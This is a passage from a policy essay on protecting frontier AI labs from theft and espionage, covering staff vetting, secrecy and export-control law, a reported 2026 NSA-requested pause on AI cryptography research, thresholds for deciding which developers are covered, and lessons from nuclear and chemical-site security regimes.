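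Mitch and colleagues describe three forms such a service could take. The government could extend full clearances to lab staff whose work has no connection to a federal contract. This is the most thorough option, but only US citizens qualify. The government could instead run selected parts of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, and let the lab decide what to do with the result. That could cover foreign nationals, though the agency that investigates clearance applicants would need new legal authority. In the lightest option, labs would submit names and receive a pass or fail. This is cheap but can catch only people the government already knows something about.

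Clearances also let staff read classified intelligence about who is targeting their company, but they need a secure room to read it in and cannot share it with uncleared colleagues. A short declassified summary may be more useful to a security team that has to act on a warning quickly. The clearance system also has a substantial backlog, and adding thousands of AI researchers would lengthen it.

### Employment law and foreign-born researchers

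A lab that voluntarily tightens its vetting takes a legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most of them to favour citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks discriminated against non-citizens. Both laws make exceptions for certain government security requirements, so a federal rule could protect a lab from liability it would risk by taking the same step voluntarily. This is a reason for a mandate even if labs are careful. It is also a reason to draft the mandate narrowly, since the people it excludes would lose their current protection against discrimination.

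State law also makes vetting harder. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about.

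Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state procedures for a few defined roles. Either would solve Lyons's problem but put the candidate at a disadvantage, because government databases contain outdated and incomplete entries, and someone who never sees the evidence cannot correct it. A right of appeal to a cleared reviewer would help, especially for the innocent people whom any broad screening flags.

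Strict rules on nationality would affect a large part of the field. Just Security reports that CSET found about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS in 2024, 38 percent earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The 70 percent figure overstates how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Even so, a lab would probably lose some of its best people, and China actively recruits researchers like them.

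### Laws that can keep private research secret

Ordinary classification covers information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it normally does not cover a training method that a company invents with its own money. Three other bodies of law apply more broadly to private research.

The Atomic Energy Act is the broadest of these laws. Since 1946, US law has treated data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of their fuel, as restricted from the moment it is created, without an official having to review it first. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government has long maintained that the rule applies to private citizens who work out such information for themselves. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on unclassified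 sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Congress could write a similar rule for AI, but its scope would be hard to define. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to design a warhead, but more efficient ways to train a model are useful in ordinary products and may differ only slightly from published methods. If such methods were classified from the moment someone thought of them, a researcher could break the law by explaining a new idea to an uncleared colleague.

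Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows certain patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. Inventors risk two years in prison if they disobey, but can claim compensation if they comply. Orders can cover inventions developed without government funding. The law may miss AI methods that labs keep as trade secrets, because it depends on someone applying for a patent.

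Export controls are more likely to matter in practice. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees. Published research and basic research intended for publication are exempt, but research that a lab keeps to itself does not qualify for that exemption. Just Security argues that some answers from frontier models can themselves be controlled technology, such as those produced when testing whether a model can help design weapons. A foreign employee who runs such a test could therefore receive an unintended export.

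Companies in aerospace and chipmaking have for decades used written plans that set out which employees may see which controlled work. Some cases still need a licence. Each application covers one person, who must stay off the controlled work while it is pending. Nationals of partner countries can often use an exception, but Chinese nationals have no comparable one, and the separate rules for military technology set a policy of refusing them licences. Just Security suggests excluding such employees from weapons-related tests while letting them keep their general access to models.

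The US government went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic cut off its own foreign staff's access and, because it could not sort its users by nationality, suspended both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but it could send a similar letter about another model.

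### The fight over academic cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, is the closest precedent for government control of private research in computing. Until the 1970s, the NSA did almost all the cryptography research in the United States. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could listen to.

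In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break the weapons export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers were worried, so Hellman presented his students' papers himself. A year later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required a licence to disclose cryptographic ideas developed by private researchers.

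The NSA also tried to restrict research through patent secrecy orders. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed such orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders provoked protests, and the government withdrew them within months.

The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise with the universities. In 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Some researchers took part and others ignored the scheme, which faded as the field grew. It let the NSA see some papers early without going to court, but it could not stop researchers who disagreed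 or worked abroad from publishing.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, took the free-speech question to court in 1995. In the early 1990s the State Department had told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a government veto on speech before publication. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeal court agreed, two to one. The majority objected that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion", with no firm deadlines and no adequate review by a court.

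*Bernstein* did not quite settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it did. The appeal court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case with more judges. Before it could, the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the rules. A broad licensing system for publishing AI research would therefore face serious constitutional doubts, but a narrow one with deadlines and court review might survive.

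Two other episodes left many cryptographers distrustful of the NSA. Castro (2026) recalls both in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, an article for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. In 2013 documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. The US standards agency NIST later withdrew the affected algorithm.

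### The December 2026 episode

The latest dispute began with discoveries inside the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The NSA had already called, on 2 December, for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attack by quantum computers and does not have the newly found weaknesses.

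On 6 December the news site Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, by its chief executive (VandeHei, 2026). The article reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, partly because China might steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause. VandeHei could not tell whether all of them had. He named no legal basis for the request and called the policy "smart, proactive thinking".

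Reuters reported more detail the same day, citing two anonymous sources. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters text, describes three rules under consideration. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. The sources also said that all three companies had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been paused since October.

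The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the labs as a joint defence against foreign spies. The NSA could have asked for a pause in one field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

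No one has publicly identified a legal authority for the pause. Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) calls the NSA's move a directive that would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, but finds the authority unclear. None of the laws above fits well. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover cryptography, a secrecy order needs a patent application, and guarding against the spread of American cryptography has historically been the Commerce Department's job. Most likely, the NSA made a request and the companies agreed. They had reason to cooperate with a government that had forced two models offline in June, though they may also have thought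 the request sensible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

An informal arrangement like this is hard to challenge in court. Bernstein could sue because an official had told him he needed a licence, but a company that agrees to stop has nothing to sue over. An academic whose AI tool no longer answers questions about ciphers has a complaint mainly against the company. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing other people's speech. A case against the NSA would probably depend on whether it had threatened the labs or merely asked, a question that no public evidence settles.

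The extent of the pause is also uncertain. At the end of November, when its work was supposedly on hold, Anthropic published several papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies some post-quantum standards. It may have finished them earlier, or the pause may have covered only attacks on widely used systems. The companies confirm only that they have restricted access to their findings, are withholding their methods and are strengthening safeguards against the use of their models to attack common cryptography.

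### Secrecy against its costs

There is a good case for keeping a specific attack secret for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans, and many organisations will take longer. Publishing a working method before these moves are finished would help attackers more than defenders. A warning that withholds the method still gives people a reason to upgrade, and security researchers usually handle software flaws in a similar way.

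Stopping the search for weaknesses is much harder to justify. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, since a flaw exists whether or not an American lab finds it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A Reuters source said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that gap applied to cryptography, a 60-day standstill would use up two-thirds of it. The estimate concerns models in general, so the gap in cryptography could be quite different, but a long pause clearly favors whoever is behind.

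The clearance proposal would also shrink the group looking for flaws. According to Geo News, labs would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or reserve key research for Americans, and some cryptographers fear that the government could classify the cryptographers' own work and forbid them to see it. If the NSA gets a first look, it may be tempted to keep a useful flaw to itself, because it also breaks foreign codes. The 2013 revelations gave outsiders reason to want someone else to know about the flaw too. Discoveries like Blaze's are lost when only the government and its chosen experts can examine a system.

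These arguments apply less well to the algorithmic insights that labs want to protect. People need to know when a cipher is broken so that they can replace it, but a cheaper way to train a model doesn't require anyone to replace anything, so keeping it secret does little to slow anyone's defence. Secrecy still limits which researchers can work on the method and makes it harder for outside experts to find faults in how a company trains its models. A government could reduce both problems by restricting a short list of methods for a fixed period and giving independent reviewers access.

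## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A security mandate needs a test for who must obey it. A test that is too broad makes firms with nothing worth stealing pay for costly protections, while one that is too narrow may leave a valuable model on an ordinary server. The test can be based on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, the company's size or research spending, or whether a government uses the model.

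| Test | What it measures | Who measures it | When the answer comes | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer; its cloud provider could check | Roughly, before training starts | Misses efficient models and catches dated ones |
| Capability | Scores on tests of skills such as hacking | The developer, a government office or an outside evaluator | Mostly after training | Comes late and discourages developers from looking |
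| Company size or spending | Revenue, staff or research budget | The company's accountants and auditors | From last year's accounts or this year's budget | Misses small labs with strong models |
| Government use | Whether an agency buys or uses the model | The agency | When the agency signs a contract | Misses labs that do not sell to the government |

It also matters whether outsiders can check which developers and models are covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, cites a New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many concluded that it did not.

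### Training compute

Existing rules mostly count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic. For a language model, the usual estimate is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore needs

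6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and just below California's threshold of 10^26.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If the example model had two trillion parameters in total, using that figure by mistake would give 3.6 × 10^26, well over both thresholds.

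Developers can also calculate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. The same training would take about 130 days on 20,000 chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, so it could roughly check the developer's figure. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the compute rules it examined rely on what developers report, with no independent technical check.

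The main advantage of a compute test is that it can identify a model before there are finished weights to steal. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main run starts, and the AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Large training runs also need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called compute the most suitable metric then available for picking out models that deserve scrutiny.

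### Why compute lines weaken

The example covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), cited estimates that these later stages took 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute. The example's total would then be exactly 10^26 at 10 percent and about 1.1 × 10^26 at 20 percent, which is over California's threshold.

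Whether a model is covered depends on what compute its developer has to count. The Commission includes compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards the data, but excludes failed experiments that only teach the staff something. It also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. An estimate of 9 × 10^25 could therefore represent a true figure between 6.3 × 10^25 and 1.17 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but California's threshold falls within it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow counting rules let developers leave out substantial parts of their work, and proposes counting nearly everything a project uses.

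Distillation creates a larger security gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that distils a large model into a small one does not have to count the compute used to train the large one. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability while falling below the compute threshold, and its weights are easier to steal because the file is smaller.

A developer can also get more from a model by letting it work longer on each question. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding this way, although it would almost certainly have fallen below a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that extra computing at the time of use might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. Anyone who stole such a model would have to pay for that extra computing each time they used it,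 which could deter a criminal gang but probably not a state with its own data centres.

Fixed compute thresholds can also become too high or too low over time. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, a developer could match the example model two years later with an eighth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold. But the largest training runs have also doubled in size about every six months, a tenfold rise in 20 months, so a threshold that only the largest model exceeds today could soon cover dozens of ordinary ones. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

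Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the alternatives are worse. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that user numbers and spending track a model's performance less closely than compute does, and that many alternatives can be measured only after release. It also argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret training run and lie to the government about it. That seems right, but understating a run's compute to stay just below the threshold would be much easier than hiding the whole run. *The California Report* recommends compute only as a simple first filter, which would let regulators screen models early without treating compute as a measure of danger.

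### Measured capability

A capability test measures the danger more directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Executive Order 14409 uses a capability test for hacking, with a classified threshold. Developers run most of these tests themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing office, also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

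Requiring protections by the time of release may still be too late, because the weights exist throughout training and developers regularly save copies in case a run fails. Suppose testing takes a month after the 130-day run ends, and the result obliges the developer to add protections that take another three months to install. The finished model would spend four months under the old protections, and nearly finished copies would spend longer. At the highest security levels, the wait would be years. Developers would have needed to protect the algorithmic insights behind the model before training began.

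Testing copies of the model saved during training would give some earlier warning. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capabilities are hardest to judge during training and may not be settled until training ends. Results also depend on how much computing power testers let the model use for each answer. A government could instead use forecasts, or assume that a lab's next model will be at least as capable as its last. The Commission already considers forecast test scores when a developer argues that its model should be exempt from the systemic-risk rules.

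A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding them brings new duties. The government could make testing compulsory, but it would then need another criterion to decide whose models to test. Capability results are more useful for later decisions, such as whether a model already covered by the rules needs stronger protection.

### Use by government

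An agency can make security a condition of buying or using a model. The company learns the terms before it signs, and the agency can often impose them without a new law. CSIS reasons that because the US government works with most leading AI companies, each of them needs sound security.

Security conditions in government contracts bind only the companies that accept those contracts. They can also leave some copies of a model unprotected. If an agency requires its copy to run in a secure government data centre, identical weights may still be on the company's commercial servers, where a thief could steal them. To prevent theft, the contract would have to cover every copy of the model, including those on the company's own servers. A condition that applied broadly to AI suppliers would also cover small transcription tools that no foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

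### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the companies that build frontier models rather than the models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated only five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems, and expected this group to change more slowly than the models.

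One argument for regulating AI developers as whole institutions is that they resemble banks. A safe financial product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so much of financial regulation applies to the whole institution. An AI developer's products similarly depend on its staff, internal systems and other models. A drug, by contrast, changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product.

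The argument applies well to security. A company might guard an algorithmic secret carelessly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A rule about models above some FLOP count could easily miss both failures, because neither is a property of a model. Congress could try to list the secrets that companies must protect, but adversaries might learn from the list what to look for.

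Regulating companies also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The Commission treats a model as the same one whatever its provider does to it after the start of its main pre-training run. A company rule could instead require the developer to secure all its frontier work.

One objection to a spending threshold is that a developer could split its spending among several legal entities to keep each below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements, for example by treating banks under common control as one. Such an attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

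A harder objection to answer is that money is a poor guide to what a lab can build. *The California Report* warns that company-size tests may miss firms like DeepSeek, which built influential models as a small company, while catching large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test of AI spending would exclude most of those large firms but could still miss a capable lab that spends little. It would also need accounting rules, such as how to divide the cost of chips used for both research and paying customers. Disputes over these rules would matter less than disputes over compute if frontier developers spend far more than the threshold.

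Dangerous capabilities may also spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer to this. But this spread is less of a problem for a rule against theft than for general safety regulation. If dozens of firms can build a dangerous model, an attacker gains little by stealing one, and strict security at a handful of companies would no longer keep the capability scarce.

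### Combining the tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid in which training a single large model brings the whole company under the rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that US Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, combines the tests in a similar way. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a "large" one if it and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

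The bill would let officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would keep ordinary models from being covered as computing gets cheaper, but if an efficient new method produced dangerous models below 10^26, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

The EU's system is more flexible. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can seek an exemption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot cite its safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In that case, the developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it, whereas duties for a model above the threshold begin as soon as the model crosses it. An advanced model trained with less compute may therefore go without the required protection during the months when theft would be most damaging.

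Security requirements would work better if they applied when either a developer's planned compute or its planned spending exceeded a threshold, rather than only when both did. They would cover more firms that turned out not to need covering, but the government could exempt those firms once tests showed their models were well behind the frontier.

### Models for internal use

A rule that applies only after release misses the models a developer keeps for internal use, which may be its most capable. The EU's rules depend on a company "placing" a model on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can include using a model internally for processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) therefore warns companies not to assume that an in-house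 model is out of scope.

The AI Act's coverage is less clear for a model that a lab in California uses only to do AI research. The model may never reach the European market, and the Act excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. If the lab later sells the model in Europe, the Commission will treat its lifecycle, and the cybersecurity duty, as having begun with the main pre-training run, but that would come too late to prevent any theft before the sale.

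The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem because it covers developers from the start of training. Large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

### Cloud firms and other holders of weights

Many developers run their models in data centres owned by cloud companies. The cloud company controls the guards, the building and often the computers, while the developer decides which of its own staff can use the weights. CSIS notes that California's current law and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would also have applied to companies that supply computing power.

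A developer can pass its security duties to a cloud firm by contract, but a small lab may have little bargaining power over a large supplier. The law could instead require anyone who knowingly holds a copy of a protected model to meet the same standard. That would also cover evaluators, and customers who run the model on their own machines. Because a cloud firm may not know what is in a customer's encrypted files, the developer would have to tell it which files contain protected weights.

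Ansari describes proposals for cloud providers to keep records and check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks are much easier for a training run that takes months than for millions of short requests to a finished model. They could help a government find developers that had not declared themselves, but they would not secure the model weights.

### Small entrants

An exemption for small companies would help them compete, but a small lab with a frontier model may be an attractive target because the model is worth stealing and the lab has fewer people to guard it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab with $3 billion from investors, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and no product to sell would not meet the revenue threshold for a large developer. It would not have to write a security plan to prevent the theft of its weights, though it would have to report a theft within 72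 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened.

Companies that modify other developers' models raise a similar problem. The Commission generally treats a modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model. A firm could use much less than that to make the model considerably better at hacking, and the developer's duties would not cover the new version on the firm's servers.

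A government could base the required level of protection on the model and the amount of help it offers on the size of the company. For example, it could offer small labs space in a shared secure facility. New entrants would also need time to comply. The FRONTIER Act gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies as large to publish and follow its safety and security framework. That may be enough time for a written plan, but not for major changes to buildings or hardware.

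### Models with published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Limits on outgoing data and on who can read the files then serve no purpose for the published version. Watching customers for signs of distillation also becomes mostly pointless, since a competitor can run the model on its own machines.

Protection before release still matters. A thief who takes the weights early gets a head start, and may get a version without the safeguards the developer planned to add. The developer may also find a dangerous ability in final testing and decide not to publish the weights, which does little good if someone has already stolen a copy.

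Tampering may do more damage when weights are published than when they are private, because everyone who downloads a sabotaged model gets the hidden fault and the developer cannot recall the copies. An attacker could also replace the official file after release. Developers therefore still need to control changes during training and digitally sign the finished file so that users can check it is genuine. If the developer distilled the published model from a larger one that remains private, the larger model needs full protection, as do unpublished training methods.

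The AI Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers still have the cybersecurity duty. It would make little sense to read that duty as requiring them to keep secret a file that anyone can download. The FRONTIER Act's framework would have to cover the security of "nonpublic model weights", which includes preventing unauthorised changes to a model before release. It would not have to cover tampering with the official download after release, because the weights are then public, but the developer would still have to report such tampering as a critical safety incident.

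## Lessons from nuclear plants, chemical sites, defence contractors and power grids

Once a government has decided which developers to cover, it has to define their duties and check whether they comply. US agencies have done this in other industries for decades. Mitch and colleagues studied several of these regimes for lessons, but they warn against treating them as best practice. Some features may exist only as concessions made to get a law passed. Too little public data exists on the covered firms' security to tell which approach protects best. Most of the available figures count inspections, findings and certificates, and a firm that does well on these measures may still be easy to steal from.

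| Regime | What it protects | Overseer | Form of the rules | Main checks | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Reactors and weapons-usable uranium | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Repel a defined attacker | Inspections, mock attacks | Fines, loss of licence |
| Chemical sites (CFATS, lapsed 2023) | Dangerous chemicals | CISA | 18 performance standards, four risk tiers | Approval of plans, inspections | Orders to fix gaps, fines |
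| Classified contractors (NISP) | Government secrets held by firms | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Detailed procedures | Reports and reviews | Loss of clearance, prosecution |
| Defence suppliers (DFARS and CMMC) | Sensitive unclassified defence data | The Pentagon | 110 requirements for the more sensitive data | Self-assessment, some government assessments | Loss of contracts, fraud claims |
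| Power grid (NERC CIP) | Large power plants and transmission lines | An industry body under a federal regulator | Standards that the industry drafts | Audits and self-reports | Fines |
| Cloud services (FedRAMP) | Federal data in commercial clouds | General Services Administration | Controls at three impact levels | Outside assessors, regular scans | Loss of authorisation |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | Card data | An industry council | 12 detailed requirements | Scans and audits | Fines, loss of card processing |
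| Dangerous pathogens | Listed germs and toxins | Two federal departments | Registration and security plans | FBI checks on staff, inspections | Loss of registration, prosecution |

### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the United States. Its main security rule describes an attacking force with particular equipment and tactics, known as the design-basis threat. Every plant must be able to stop this force from causing a release of radiation. Two fuel plants that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to prevent its theft. RAND's security levels for AI are similarly defined by the kind of attacker each level should stop.

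The NRC stages mock attacks on each plant every three years to find out whether it could repel this force. Inspectors tour the site, run drills on a model of it and write scenarios that exploit its likely weaknesses, with help from active-duty special operations troops. A team of attackers then uses simulated weapons and explosives to try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core. One team of guards tries to stop them while another keeps protecting the plant.

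The guards succeeded in 30 of the 33 exercises in 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. They failed in two, and in the other the attackers destroyed part of their target before the guards stopped them. The NRC has recorded no more than two failures in any year since 2018.

Plants did far worse in earlier tests. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of the agency, recounts that the NRC had tested 57 of 68 plants by 1998. The mock attackers won at 27 of them, or 47 percent, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. The NRC ended the programme after the industry pressed it to, and Congress made mock attacks compulsory after 11 September 2001.

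The failure rate in 2025 was 6 percent. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because one counts plants and the other counts exercises. Repeated testing probably explains some of the fall, and easier scenarios could also explain some of it. The plants knew in both periods that the attack was coming, so the results show the guards at their best.

Between mock attacks, inspectors check everything from access controls to drug testing. Their 162 inspections in 2025 produced 64 findings, nearly all in the least serious categories. Cybersecurity was by far the weakest area, with 41 of the 61 findings at reactors from only 26 checks. The ten other areas produced 20 findings from 259 checks. The NRC began these routine cybersecurity inspections in 2022 and expects the number of findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature. Still, an industry with decades of experience in physical security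 has had much more trouble protecting its computers. This is relevant to AI labs because most of what they have to protect is stored on computers.

Inspection findings fell by 48 percent from 2024, which the NRC attributes to better results in several areas and a more selective approach to inspection. But some of the drop may come from fewer and smaller inspections. A government shutdown cut the number of inspections by a tenth, and from June 2025 inspectors checked only the minimum sample unless a plant was performing poorly.

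The NRC can fine an operator or suspend or revoke its licence. Yet each time a plant has failed a mock attack since 2018, the result has been only a finding of "very low" significance, which requires no further action once the plant has fixed the problem. That may be reasonable if the faults were small, but outsiders cannot judge because the agency keeps the details secret to avoid helping real attackers.

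The regime is becoming less strict. In February 2026 the NRC's executive director proposed changes to the inspections in line with a presidential order to reform the agency (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). The commissioners then directed staff to cut the security inspection procedures from 11 to four while still covering every main area. After the 2026–2028 round of mock attacks, the NRC plans to watch a single exercise that the plant runs itself.

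The NRC emphasises in a fact sheet that, under the revised process, plants will help develop the scenarios but the agency will still review and approve them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that this phases out an independent test. The critics have some support from the NRC, which acknowledges in one document that inspectors still find deficiencies in these exercises despite many earlier rounds.

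### Chemical sites

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, were meant to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them where they were stored. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of the sites the standards covered.

CISA, which ran the programme, first collected details of each site's chemicals and sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers. Each of these sites wrote its own security plan to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access. If the plan looked adequate on paper, inspectors visited to check that it matched the site before CISA approved it. Inspectors returned every year or two.

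According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*, more than 45,000 sites had submitted details by June 2023, but the programme then covered only 3,242 of them, about 7 percent. Of those 3,242 sites, 3,070 had approved plans. Over the programme's life, inspectors carried out 10,785 compliance inspections and 10,511 visits or calls to help sites comply. The nearly equal numbers suggest that CISA put a lot of effort into advising sites as well as catching failures.

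The plans alone did not keep sites secure. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, reported that CISA was inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. Murray ran the programme, and these figures were part of an appeal to Congress to restore it. The trade magazine Bulk Transporter cites a Homeland Security figure that sites increased their security measures by almost 60 percent under CFATS. This figure counts measures, so it is weak evidence of how well they would have worked.

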